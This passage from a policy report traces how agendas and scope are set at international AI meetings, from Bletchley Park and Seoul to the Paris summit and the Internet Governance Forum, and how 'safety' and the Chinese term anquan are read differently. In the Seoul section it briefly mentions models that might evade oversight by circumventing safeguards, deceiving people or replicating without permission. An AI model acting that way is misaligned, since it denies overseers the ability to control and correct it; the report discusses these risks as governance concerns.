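# International meetings on AI governance: how their agendas are set and why those on safety struggle to define their scope

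## How international AI meetings get their agendas, and what "safety" can mean

Governments have held international summits on AI since November 2023. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran the second from Seoul in May 2024, France hosted the third in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in February 2026. The United Nations, the G7 and a network of government testing institutes have separately taken up AI. These meetings seldom make law. Most end in a declaration, statement or call, known together as outcome documents, which usually commit the governments that sign them politically but not legally.

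Participants have disagreed from early on about scope, meaning which subjects a meeting or its outcome document covers and which it expressly excludes. Some want a narrow agenda limited to severe risks from the most capable AI systems. Others want a broad one that combines safety with aims such as development, access to computing power, jobs, rights or the environment.

Supporters of a narrow agenda usually speak of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, prefer "advanced AI", which they define as systems that match or exceed today's most powerful ones. Both definitions shift as models improve, so a government that agrees to discuss frontier AI agrees to discuss systems that nobody has built yet. The memo, written shortly before the Paris summit, lists three possible scopes for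 the series: the safety of advanced AI alone, as at Bletchley; its safety and benefits, as at Seoul; or both plus matters that have little to do with advanced AI in particular, such as the future of work, as in the French plan. They wanted advanced AI to stay at the centre because no other forum specialised in it.

### Five kinds of forum

In a host-led summit, the host government controls the agenda, the guest list and the first draft, and there is no permanent secretariat. The United Kingdom invited 28 participants to Bletchley, while France expected more than 90 countries at its summit. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. But a host has this control for only one meeting, and the next host can drop the subject.

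In United Nations processes, by contrast, no single government controls the agenda. All 193 member states take part, and at the start of each yearly session the General Assembly divides its agenda items among the plenary and six main committees. Keeping a subject out is hard because every member has one it cares about.

Clubs such as the G7 have a fixed membership. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) describes a group with no legal existence or permanent secretariat, whose yearly presidency hosts the summit, organises the ministerial meetings and decides which outsiders to invite. This arrangement resembles a host-led summit, but the other members matter more in practice because the group has only seven members and each will hold the presidency in turn. The strongest member may matter most. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto found that discussions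 at the Evian summit in June 2026 centred on minerals, trade and Iran, close to President Trump's priorities, although France held the presidency.

Technical networks connect specialist bodies. In early 2025, for example, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes linked institutes from nine countries with the European AI Office for research and testing. China was not a member. The institutes decide together what to work on, so they tend to choose questions they can answer in a laboratory. The ministries that oversee them can also change their missions.

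The remaining kind of meeting is private or multi-stakeholder. In private meetings, academics, former officials and civil-society leaders discuss what their governments cannot or will not discuss in public. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) calls this Track 2 diplomacy and cites recurring talks between American and Chinese experts. The organisers choose the subject, so the agenda can be as narrow as they like. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a 2024 meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists agreed a statement on red lines that frontier development should not cross. The statement did not bind any government. In multi-stakeholder meetings, companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments, and all of them may help set the programme.

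### From the choice of host to the final text

A meeting's agenda starts to form when a government becomes the host. The G7 rotates the role among its members, and the UN climate conferences rotate it among regions and take bids. The AI summits have had no fixed procedure for choosing a host, so a government that wants a subject discussed can offer to hold the next meeting, and the others have no formal opportunity to object. Velasco and colleagues proposed rotating the summits among regions, with competing bids and the host chosen two years ahead.

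The host then writes a concept note, a few pages on the theme, the aims and the results it hopes for. A subject is easiest to add at this stage, because only the host's own officials have to agree. Next, the host consults other governments, companies and researchers. In the G7, the leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, do much of this work. Anyone consulted can suggest a subject, but the host decides whether to keep it.

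Working groups turn some of the surviving subjects into papers. France used several before the Paris summit, and its 2026 G7 presidency planned almost 60. A subject with its own group gains a chair, a document and people who will object if it is dropped. Coordination suffers, though, and groups working separately may give the drafters papers that do not fit together.

The next step is writing the first draft. Whoever writes it has an advantage, because they can leave out a subject without giving a reason, while any delegation that wants it added has to propose wording and find allies. At a summit, the host writes the draft. At the United Nations, the states sponsoring a resolution usually write it, or a chair whom the members have accepted does.

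Delegations then go through the draft line by line, and every participant can propose additions and deletions. They also trade, accepting a paragraph they dislike in exchange for one they want, which negotiation theorists call issue linkage. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that diplomats treat wording from earlier consensus documents as "agreed language", which they can reuse without negotiating it again. A subject included in one text is therefore easier to include in the next, unless states had to vote on it or some of them disowned it.

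States at disarmament meetings have disagreed over scope, objecting to both broad and narrow readings. At a 2018 conference on small arms, two states objected to paragraphs on ammunition. After many years of avoiding votes on substance, the conference voted on the paragraphs and then adopted the whole document by 98 to none. In a UN group on digital security, China, Russia, Iran and others complained in 2023 that the report covered human rights and overemphasised gender. Two years later, the United States objected to references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, in the same group's final report.

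### Consensus and signature

The last step is adoption or signature, and the choice between them changes what an objector can do. Under the consensus rule, a meeting adopts a text only if no participating state objects. The chair commonly asks whether there is consensus, hears no formal objection and declares the matter decided. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, this rests on the chair's own sense of the meeting. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because a state may dislike half the text and stay silent. But according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations, consensus fails if 192 members agree and one asks for a vote. Member states still adopt roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions by consensus. The resolutions are not binding, and governments are more likely to act on text they have accepted.

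When the consensus rule also applies to the choice of subjects, it can keep a body from negotiating at all. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years, because its members disagree about what to negotiate and a single state's refusal can prevent talks from starting. Ebo and Prizeman add that other states can hide behind the one that objects, so the objection may have more support than it appears to.

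A text can still be adopted when some states object to it. A state can let the text through and dissociate itself from particular paragraphs, as the United States did with the digital security report. Supporters can also move the text to a body that votes. After North Korea, Iran and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. If a state proposes an amendment, the majority can reject it before it reaches the text. In September 2024 Russia proposed a late change to the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging UN declaration. The African Group's motion to take no action on the change passed by 143 votes to 7, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote.

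A government that objects to a declaration has less power when governments sign one by one than when each holds a veto. It can refuse to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris, but the others can still publish the text. The threat of refusing gives states very unequal bargaining power. A declaration on frontier AI loses much of its point without the country that is home to most of the leading developers, so American diplomats can expect a host to cut paragraphs for them that it would keep over a small state's protests.

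Companies, researchers and civil-society groups have no right to block a text in either procedure. They can influence it earlier, through the host's invitation, consultations, working groups and scientific reports that delegations rely on, or by advising a delegation. France's G7 presidency named 13 engagement groups for civil society. Companies have additional influence because a government cannot keep a promise about how a firm will test its models unless the firm cooperates. At Seoul, companies also signed commitments of their own. Velasco and colleagues proposed giving the leading laboratories a place, perhaps as observers, in the core group of countries. Discussing the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative whose steering committee included non-governmental members, they also warned that such a committee achieves little if those members are tokens.

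### The Internet Governance Forum as a worked example

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting convened by the United Nations, goes furthest in opening its programme to outsiders. An advisory group prepares the programme. According to the IGF, the group has 40 members from governments, business and civil society, including academics and engineers. The UN Secretary-General appoints them for one year at a time. Under the IGF's *MAG Terms of Reference*, they seek "rough consensus", in which a single objection does not necessarily block a decision.

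For the 2026 meeting in Nairobi, the organisers opened a public call for five weeks. Respondents chose from eleven themes, each with its own list of issues, and could add comments. There were 232 respondents, 44% from civil society and 16% from governments (IGF, 2026). AI was the most popular theme, with 19.9% of all theme selections. Within it, 65 respondents picked "AI ethics and human rights", 41 picked "AI risks" and 22 picked "AI capacity development".

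Those figures are weak evidence of support for a broad agenda. The respondents chose to take part, and they picked from a list of options, so whoever wrote the list had already set some of the agenda. The list had one entry for AI risks, so a person afraid of losing control of advanced systems and a person afraid of faulty medical software would have ticked the same box.

The call did not settle the programme either. The IGF (2026) asked the advisory group to treat the results as "one input – not the sole determinant", and to choose the overarching theme with Kenya, the host. Kenya proposed "Governing the Future of Intelligence", a theme about AI at large. At the Nairobi preparatory meeting in June, participants wanted wording closer to the forum's subject, the internet. The advisory group preferred "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", which the secretariat sent to Kenya (IGF,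 2026). The IGF's *Words to action* announced that Kenya had agreed, with "Our Shared Responsibility" added at the end.

The theme helps determine which workshops are accepted. Anyone may propose a workshop. The secretariat removes proposals that miss formal requirements, such as three provisionally confirmed speakers, and members of the advisory group score the rest on the IGF's criteria, which include relevance to the overarching theme. The members then balance the topics and can revive a low-scoring proposal on a neglected subject. Because money and staff were limited, the secretariat could support only four year-round activities, which the advisory group chose from more than 60 proposals, according to CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026*. One of the four is on AI.

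The meeting runs from 14 to 18 December 2026. The IGF can be this open because its participants do not negotiate a text that commits governments to anything, and a state that dislikes a workshop can skip it.

### What "safety" can mean

A subject can also enter or leave an agenda without anyone proposing the change, if participants understand the title differently. "AI safety" is used in at least four senses at these meetings.

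"Safety" can mean preventing loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. It can also mean preventing misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. A third meaning covers accidents and unreliable systems, such as a diagnostic program that fails on images from an unfamiliar scanner. A fourth covers social harms, such as a hiring tool that discriminates against women. These problems need different remedies, and meetings about them should involve different participants. A few companies and governments could do much about loss of control in frontier models, while discrimination in hiring concerns every country with employers, including its labour courts.

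Researchers have not settled what "safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that people in the field often accept this definition when asked but then behave as though safety meant catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue that the definition matters because it affects whom governments treat as experts and invite to speak. Their case for a broad definition is a good one for a research field, which can grow, but it is weaker for a two-day summit, where each added subject takes time from the others.

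*Safety* also has an older meaning, from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers must show that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have abandoned this meaning to some degree, and that nobody can assess "general" safety without a context. If that is right, a summit that calls for safe general-purpose AI is asking for something no inspector could certify.

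Some people who fear catastrophe also want a broader definition of AI safety, so the dispute is not simply between them and people who don't fear it. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, signed by a group of former leaders and scientists, calls for AI safety to be "broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn of extreme risks.

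### Safety, security and *anquan*

English distinguishes "safety" from "security", but experts disagree on where to draw the line. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) ties safety to unintended harm in settings without an adversary, which leaves deliberate attacks to security. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) defines safety by the risk that a society will tolerate, and security by a policy that an owner has written. If a terrorist coaxes weapons instructions out of a chatbot, this is a security failure on the first definition because there is an adversary. On the second, it is a safety failure as well, whatever the developer's policy allowed, because safety belongs to the whole system, including foreseeable misuse.

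Governments have signalled a change of scope by changing the word they use. In 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards national security and crime.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", depending on context. Sheehan warns that it blurs the distinction between extreme AI risks, cybersecurity and the control of politically sensitive content. Officials use the word broadly. As Hellström explains in *Security*, state security includes the consolidation of the Communist Party's rule, along with economic security, cultural security and social stability.

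In July 2024, China's party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI, which the official translators rendered as "safety", but it was unclear which dangers the word covered. The clause appeared in a passage on threats to public safety, near disaster relief and biosecurity, which suggests large-scale dangers. An official explainer then mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, discussed frontier safety technology and the controllability of large models. Foreign readers could find support for nearly any interpretation, and perhaps officials in Beijing had not settled on one.

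*Anquan* covers more than censorship. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document from September 2025, lists nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that these include content control, falling demand for labour, help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control, with "circuit breakers" as a countermeasure. They expect content to remain the priority in binding rules, but a Chinese delegate who speaks of *anquan* may well have loss of control in mind, among many other things.

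### One sentence, three readings

Take the sentence "AI should be safe for all", and three invented delegations that are ready to sign it.

The first comes from a country with frontier developers. It uses "safe" to mean that people keep control of the most capable systems, and "for all" to mean everyone alive, since nobody could escape a disaster caused by losing that control. It expects these systems to be tested before release.

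The second reads the sentence in Chinese, where "safe" is translated as *anquan*. The word covers protection from foreign interference, lawful content and public order as well as human control. In this reading, "for all" means for all states, each of which decides what public order requires within its borders.

The third comes from a country with few data centres, where banks use imported credit-scoring software and chatbots handle the local languages badly. Its delegates want systems that work there and do not discriminate. They read "for all" as a promise of capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use and oversee AI.

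All three delegations are being honest, and under a consensus rule they would adopt the sentence within minutes because it requires nothing of anyone. If the sentence continued "and governments should therefore test the most capable models before release", the first delegation would still be content, though its companies may raise concerns about trade secrets. The second would ask which government would do the testing, and the third would ask whose computers would be used.

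## Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 and 2024: a narrow agenda and its first widening

Delegations to the first AI summit knew its scope before they arrived, because the host had published it. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction last updated the day before the meeting opened on 1 November, noted that AI safety had no agreed definition and described it very broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect one person or the whole world. The government chose a small part of this range for the two days at Bletchley Park.

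They chose to focus on frontier AI and two kinds of risk from it, misuse and loss of control. Their examples of misuse were biological attacks, cyberattacks and interference with critical systems. They also included systems built for a single task, known as narrow AI, if their capabilities were dangerous enough.

The officials also said they would leave misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation to bodies already working on them, including the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. They said they did not mean to minimise these risks, but they argued that frontier models were improving so fast and unpredictably that governments urgently needed to discuss them. They limited attendance to about 100 people to keep the discussion focused.

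The argument about other bodies was only partly convincing. Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia attended the Bletchley summit but did not belong to the OECD, the Council of Europe or the G7, so the UK was leaving subjects that mattered to them to forums where they had no seat. In October the government arranged four public-facing events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. These let more people give their views, but only after the government had decided the summit's scope.

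China was the most disputed guest. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. In a speech the week before the summit, Sunak answered such critics by arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. The narrow scope probably made the invitation easier to send and to accept. Biological terrorism threatens both countries, whereas a summit on AI and free expression would have set them against each other from the start. The UK still limited some discussions to a smaller group, and China did not take part when a few leaders and companies discussed government testing of new models on the second day.

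### The objections to the scope

Critics had attacked the word "frontier" months earlier. In July 2023 four AI developers launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, several critics suspected the companies wanted to postpone regulation and exempt their current products from it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" "an undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from governance.

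Strait's complaint fits the industry's definition better than the one the government later adopted. The companies had defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing models, which leaves out everything on the market. The government's definition covers models that "match or exceed" them. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as present-day examples. Existing models were therefore in scope, but many of their harms were not. If an employer used ChatGPT to sort job applications and it favoured men, that bias would be left to other forums.

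More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and campaign groups, objected to this in an open letter to Sunak two days before the summit. They called the event a missed opportunity, held behind closed doors and preoccupied with remote risks while AI was already harming people at work and elsewhere. The narrow agenda was defensible, since 100 people cannot do much about every harm from AI in two days, and it is hard to name another forum in 2023 where American and Chinese officials were discussing loss of control. The guest list was harder to defend. A small meeting can still include people who represent workers, and the government had less excuse for leaving them out when it had invited the leading AI companies.

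The discussion went beyond the two chosen risks. In the chair's statement, the UK government reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability particularly pressing, but also substantively discussed AI's wider effects on society. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credited the hosts with a precise scope and judged the summit a substantive contribution to global governance, despite the controversy over its attention to long-term risks.

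### A declaration that reaches the frontier in its fourth paragraph

The first three paragraphs of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) resemble a statement on international development. The signatories began with AI's potential for wellbeing, peace and prosperity, and with inclusive growth, sustainable development and human rights. In the second paragraph they listed areas where AI is already in use, from housing to justice, and hoped for benefits in health, education, food security and climate. The third paragraph is about risks, mostly everyday ones such as bias, unfairness, loss of privacy and deceptive content, all of which the signatories called "critically important".

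So the text brings back bias and misinformation, two of the three subjects that the UK had left to other forums. It leaves out the third, mass automation, and mentions employment only as one of the areas where AI is used.

The Bletchley Declaration turns to frontier AI in its fourth paragraph. It cites the risks of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", names cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and accepts that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

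The declaration opens broadly, but it sets an agenda only for frontier risk. That agenda comes near the end and has two items. The first is to identify the risks and build a shared scientific understanding of them. The second is for each country to develop policies based on those risks, with testing tools, evaluation metrics and more openness from developers. The signatories set themselves no such tasks on bias, public services or the digital divide. On development, they "welcome" approaches that could help poorer countries build capacity, and they resolve in general terms to work together on the broad range of risks. A government could therefore cite the declaration in support of either a broad or a narrow agenda.

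This helps explain how 28 countries and the European Union could all sign. Developing countries could point to the passages on capacity building, and the American and British governments could point to a sentence recommending "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. China could sign a text that mentioned human rights but not democracy or the rule of law. Those most worried about advanced AI got a statement about catastrophic harm that both the United States and China signed.

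The Bletchley Declaration also committed its signatories to very little. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, and the signatories twice allow for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They create no testing duty, deadline or institution, and they only "encourage" developers to be open about their plans. New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley, joined almost a year later. Governments were evidently willing to sign a statement about catastrophe, but their signatures are weak evidence that they would restrict a model because of it.

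### Seoul adds two themes

The Seoul summit took place mostly online on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). It added innovation and inclusivity as priorities alongside safety.

The Bletchley signatories had already praised growth and inclusion in their opening paragraphs. At Seoul, innovation and inclusivity became themes with their own sections, and leaders described them and safety as "interrelated goals". The ministers' section on innovation covered investment, skills, public services, energy use, and access to AI resources for small firms and universities. Their section on inclusivity covered education, linguistic diversity, the digital divide, and joint research with developing countries.

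The Seoul summit produced four texts with different scopes. Governments agreed to three of them, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The fourth, which companies agreed to, is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Scope |
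|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity, with democratic values and the environment |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration | The same leaders | The science of AI safety |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | All three themes, with detailed paragraphs on severe risks |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | Severe risks from frontier AI |

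The ten countries in the leaders' group were the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Their Declaration is the broadest of the four texts, although the group was small and its members mostly rich. The far narrower annex led to the network of national AI institutes.

The list of signatories to the ministers' text is close to the Bletchley list, but it adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, China and Ireland. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records that China still sent officials, academics and company representatives to Seoul, where they joined the ministers' discussion on safety. The references to democratic values cannot explain why China did not sign the ministers' text, because they appear only in the leaders' Declaration.

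### What the companies promised

Four developers had already agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access (cited in Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

The Seoul commitments were more detailed. The 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document on how they would manage severe risks, before the Paris summit in February 2025. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI.

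Broadly, a framework had to commit the company to assessing a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. The company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them. It also had to describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below each threshold and what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard was enough, it was not to develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to report publicly on how they were carrying it out, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

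The last step is the most demanding promise in any of the four texts. But the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The commitments were voluntary, and no outside body could enforce them.

### Compliance by 2025 and 2026

Ten of the original 16 companies had published frameworks by early 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tally by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on devices as a full response. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. Four more companies had joined the commitments by then, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

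The deadline probably helped. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of which had announced them that year. Later progress was slower, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories still had no published framework, including all three Chinese ones. However, the paper adds that 17 Chinese companies had signed separate domestic pledges in December 2024, which include safety tests before release.

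Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that most of the 16 companies had not met every part of the promise, according to a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Its examples included Meta and xAI, even though both had published some form of framework.

The most detailed assessment came from the non-profit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores rate documents rather than conduct, against standards the companies never promised to meet, so they are not compliance rates. At Seoul, the companies had agreed that outsiders or insiders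 should be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The researchers also found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and that companies typically described research directions instead of safeguards.

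It is harder still to know whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders have done few checks, partly because companies release little information and no standard external audit exists. In July 2026, reviewers at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that the frameworks had become fuller but still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes the final decision.

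Companies can also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2026 and four revisions after it. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse changes in version 3.0. The Seoul text allows such changes if the company publishes them with its reasons, so a company can weaken its framework and still keep its promise. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that seemed weaker after revision, with no clear justification, which may well breach the Seoul text.

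Since then lawmakers have made parts of the promise compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union's code of practice calls for frameworks from the companies that sign it. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that these rules build on self-regulation. A Californian prosecutor can hold a developer to its framework, but the developer writes that framework, and a vague one is hard to violate.

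### Whether Seoul diluted the series

Some people who wanted the summit series to focus on severe risks think it began to lose that focus at Seoul. The leaders' Declaration supports this view. It does not mention misuse, loss of control or catastrophe, and it refers to frontier AI only in a sentence about the responsibility of companies. Someone who read only the Bletchley and Seoul declarations would conclude that governments had become less worried within six months.

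In the ministers' text, by contrast, safety takes up six of the 13 paragraphs under the three themes and about half of the words. The ministers were also more exact than their predecessors at Bletchley, whose text referred to "issues of control" and a general concern about biotechnology. The ministers in Seoul described models that might evade human oversight by circumventing safeguards, deceiving people or replicating themselves without permission, and models that could meaningfully help non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds for severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

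Seoul produced more on severe risks than Bletchley did, if the company commitments and the agreement on safety science are included. The wider agenda did not displace these risks, perhaps because the hosts gave safety its own texts instead of trying to cover every topic in each paragraph. Britain's role as joint host may also have mattered, since its officials had a stake in continuing what they had begun.

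The critics have a better case about what came afterwards. Growth and inclusion had been part of the introduction at Bletchley, but after Seoul a host could treat them as equal to safety and cite a text that the American, British and other leaders had signed. Governments also reached Paris without agreed thresholds, so they missed the ministers' deadline for the most specific plan in their statement. The lack of any body responsible for the work between summits contributed more to that failure than the paragraphs on education or energy use did.

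### The scientific report and its scope

Bletchley's most lasting result may be a series of scientific reports. Governments at the summit asked for an evidence base on advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired the work since. An interim edition was ready for Seoul, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task. It excludes, for example, a credit-scoring program built for one bank, even if the program discriminates against thousands of people. The report has this scope because governments requested it at Bletchley, which the UK had organised around highly capable general-purpose models. They wanted to know what such models could do and how they might cause harm.

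Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition further, to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. They argue that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. The British government proposed the same division of labour in 2023. There is more reason to expect it to work this time, because the UN panel has a broad mandate and every member state has a say in the UN.

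The remaining scope is still wider than the Bletchley agenda. The 2026 edition covers eight risks. Four involve malicious use: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two are malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control). The other two are effects on labour markets and on human autonomy. The report has a chapter on jobs, although the UK had kept mass automation off the summit's agenda.

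Governments have less control over this text than over a declaration. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, but the writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. The published list of those that nominated an adviser includes China but not the United States. Governments can still put their own views in the forewords. In the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential.

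## Paris, February 2025: five themes and a statement the US and UK did not sign

France volunteered to host a summit after Bletchley Park, and by July 2024 the organisers had dropped "safety" from the title. Anne Bouverot, the special envoy President Emmanuel Macron had put in charge of preparations, explained the change on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). She said safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which in her view keeps people from being "on the front foot". The organisers chose "action" because after two summits they wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair.

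The new name was also a criticism of what Seoul had produced. Bouverot thought governments should stop adding voluntary commitments bit by bit. When the interviewer remarked that nobody checks voluntary promises, Bouverot proposed technical standards instead, with companies publishing how well they meet them. This was a reasonable response to the weakness of the Seoul commitments, but standards take years to write, and France wanted no new commitments from companies in the meantime. Bouverot also doubted that talk of frontier models meant much to citizens around the world, and preferred to discuss how AI could help with cancer detection, education and the climate.

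France also had an economic motive. Five days before the summit, Bouverot told members of the French parliament that one clear aim was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). Macron's government used the summit to announce more than €109 billion of planned investment. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, July 2024) had already concluded that France was giving misuse and loss of control a lower priority to promote its own vision of AI governance.

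### Five themes, with safety inside one

The organisers divided the summit into five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Public-interest AI, which Bouverot called the main theme, meant datasets, open models and tools that any country could use.

The AI Action Summit placed safety under trust, one of its five themes. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes safety and security as "central to trust", and the trust group planned work on cybersecurity and on serious risks from malicious use. The group also had to cover information manipulation, ethics and discrimination, so severe risks made up only part of one theme. The press kit's account of the group's plans does not mention loss of control. Before the summit, Bouverot held that there was no evidence of that risk yet.

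Some safety researchers were fairly relaxed about this arrangement before the summit. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues still regarded safety as a core part of the programme and saw advantages in including countries such as India. But they warned that a broader scope could dilute the summit series and, like Velasco and colleagues, wanted the series to focus on advanced AI.

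### Envoys, groups and consultations

Each theme had a French envoy who coordinated a contact group of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The groups began meeting in the summer of 2024. A steering committee of representatives from some 40 countries and international institutions met five times to give them general guidance. The press kit reports more than 700 participants in the groups, while the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports more than 800.

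More than 200 people worked in the public-interest AI group. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the governance group, which India co-chaired, worked for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations. The trust group included more than 20 states, about 50 civil-society organisations and about 30 companies.

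The organisers also held five meetings for civil society, attended by more than 500 organisations, and endorsed about 100 preparatory events around the world. An online consultation and a call for written submissions produced several thousand contributions. The consultation sought ideas for making AI an opportunity for all while preventing inappropriate or abusive uses, according to its report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024).

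France consulted far more widely than the UK had in 2023, but outsiders had less influence over scope than you would expect from the numbers. Bouverot was already describing public-interest AI and the future of work as tracks in July 2024, four months before the consultation report appeared. Participants could propose projects within the themes France had chosen, and about 50 were selected for display in Paris.

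France invited about 90 countries, and the final statement refers to participants from more than 100. Over 1,000 people came, including heads of government, company executives, researchers, trade unionists and artists. About 100 had attended the Bletchley summit.

The leaders had little left to negotiate when they arrived. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a draft dated 7 February, the Friday before the summit, that is nearly identical to the final text. The main change was that the draft recorded progress towards a map of existing AI governance, which the governance group had spent its seven months on, while in the final version signatories only took note of discussions in other forums.

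### What the signatories agreed

The final text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six paragraphs and covers only civil uses of AI. Its most developed passage is about access. The signatories wanted to reduce digital divides and help developing countries build capacity. Nine of them founded a public-interest AI platform to support work on data, models, auditing, computing power and training. The nine were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

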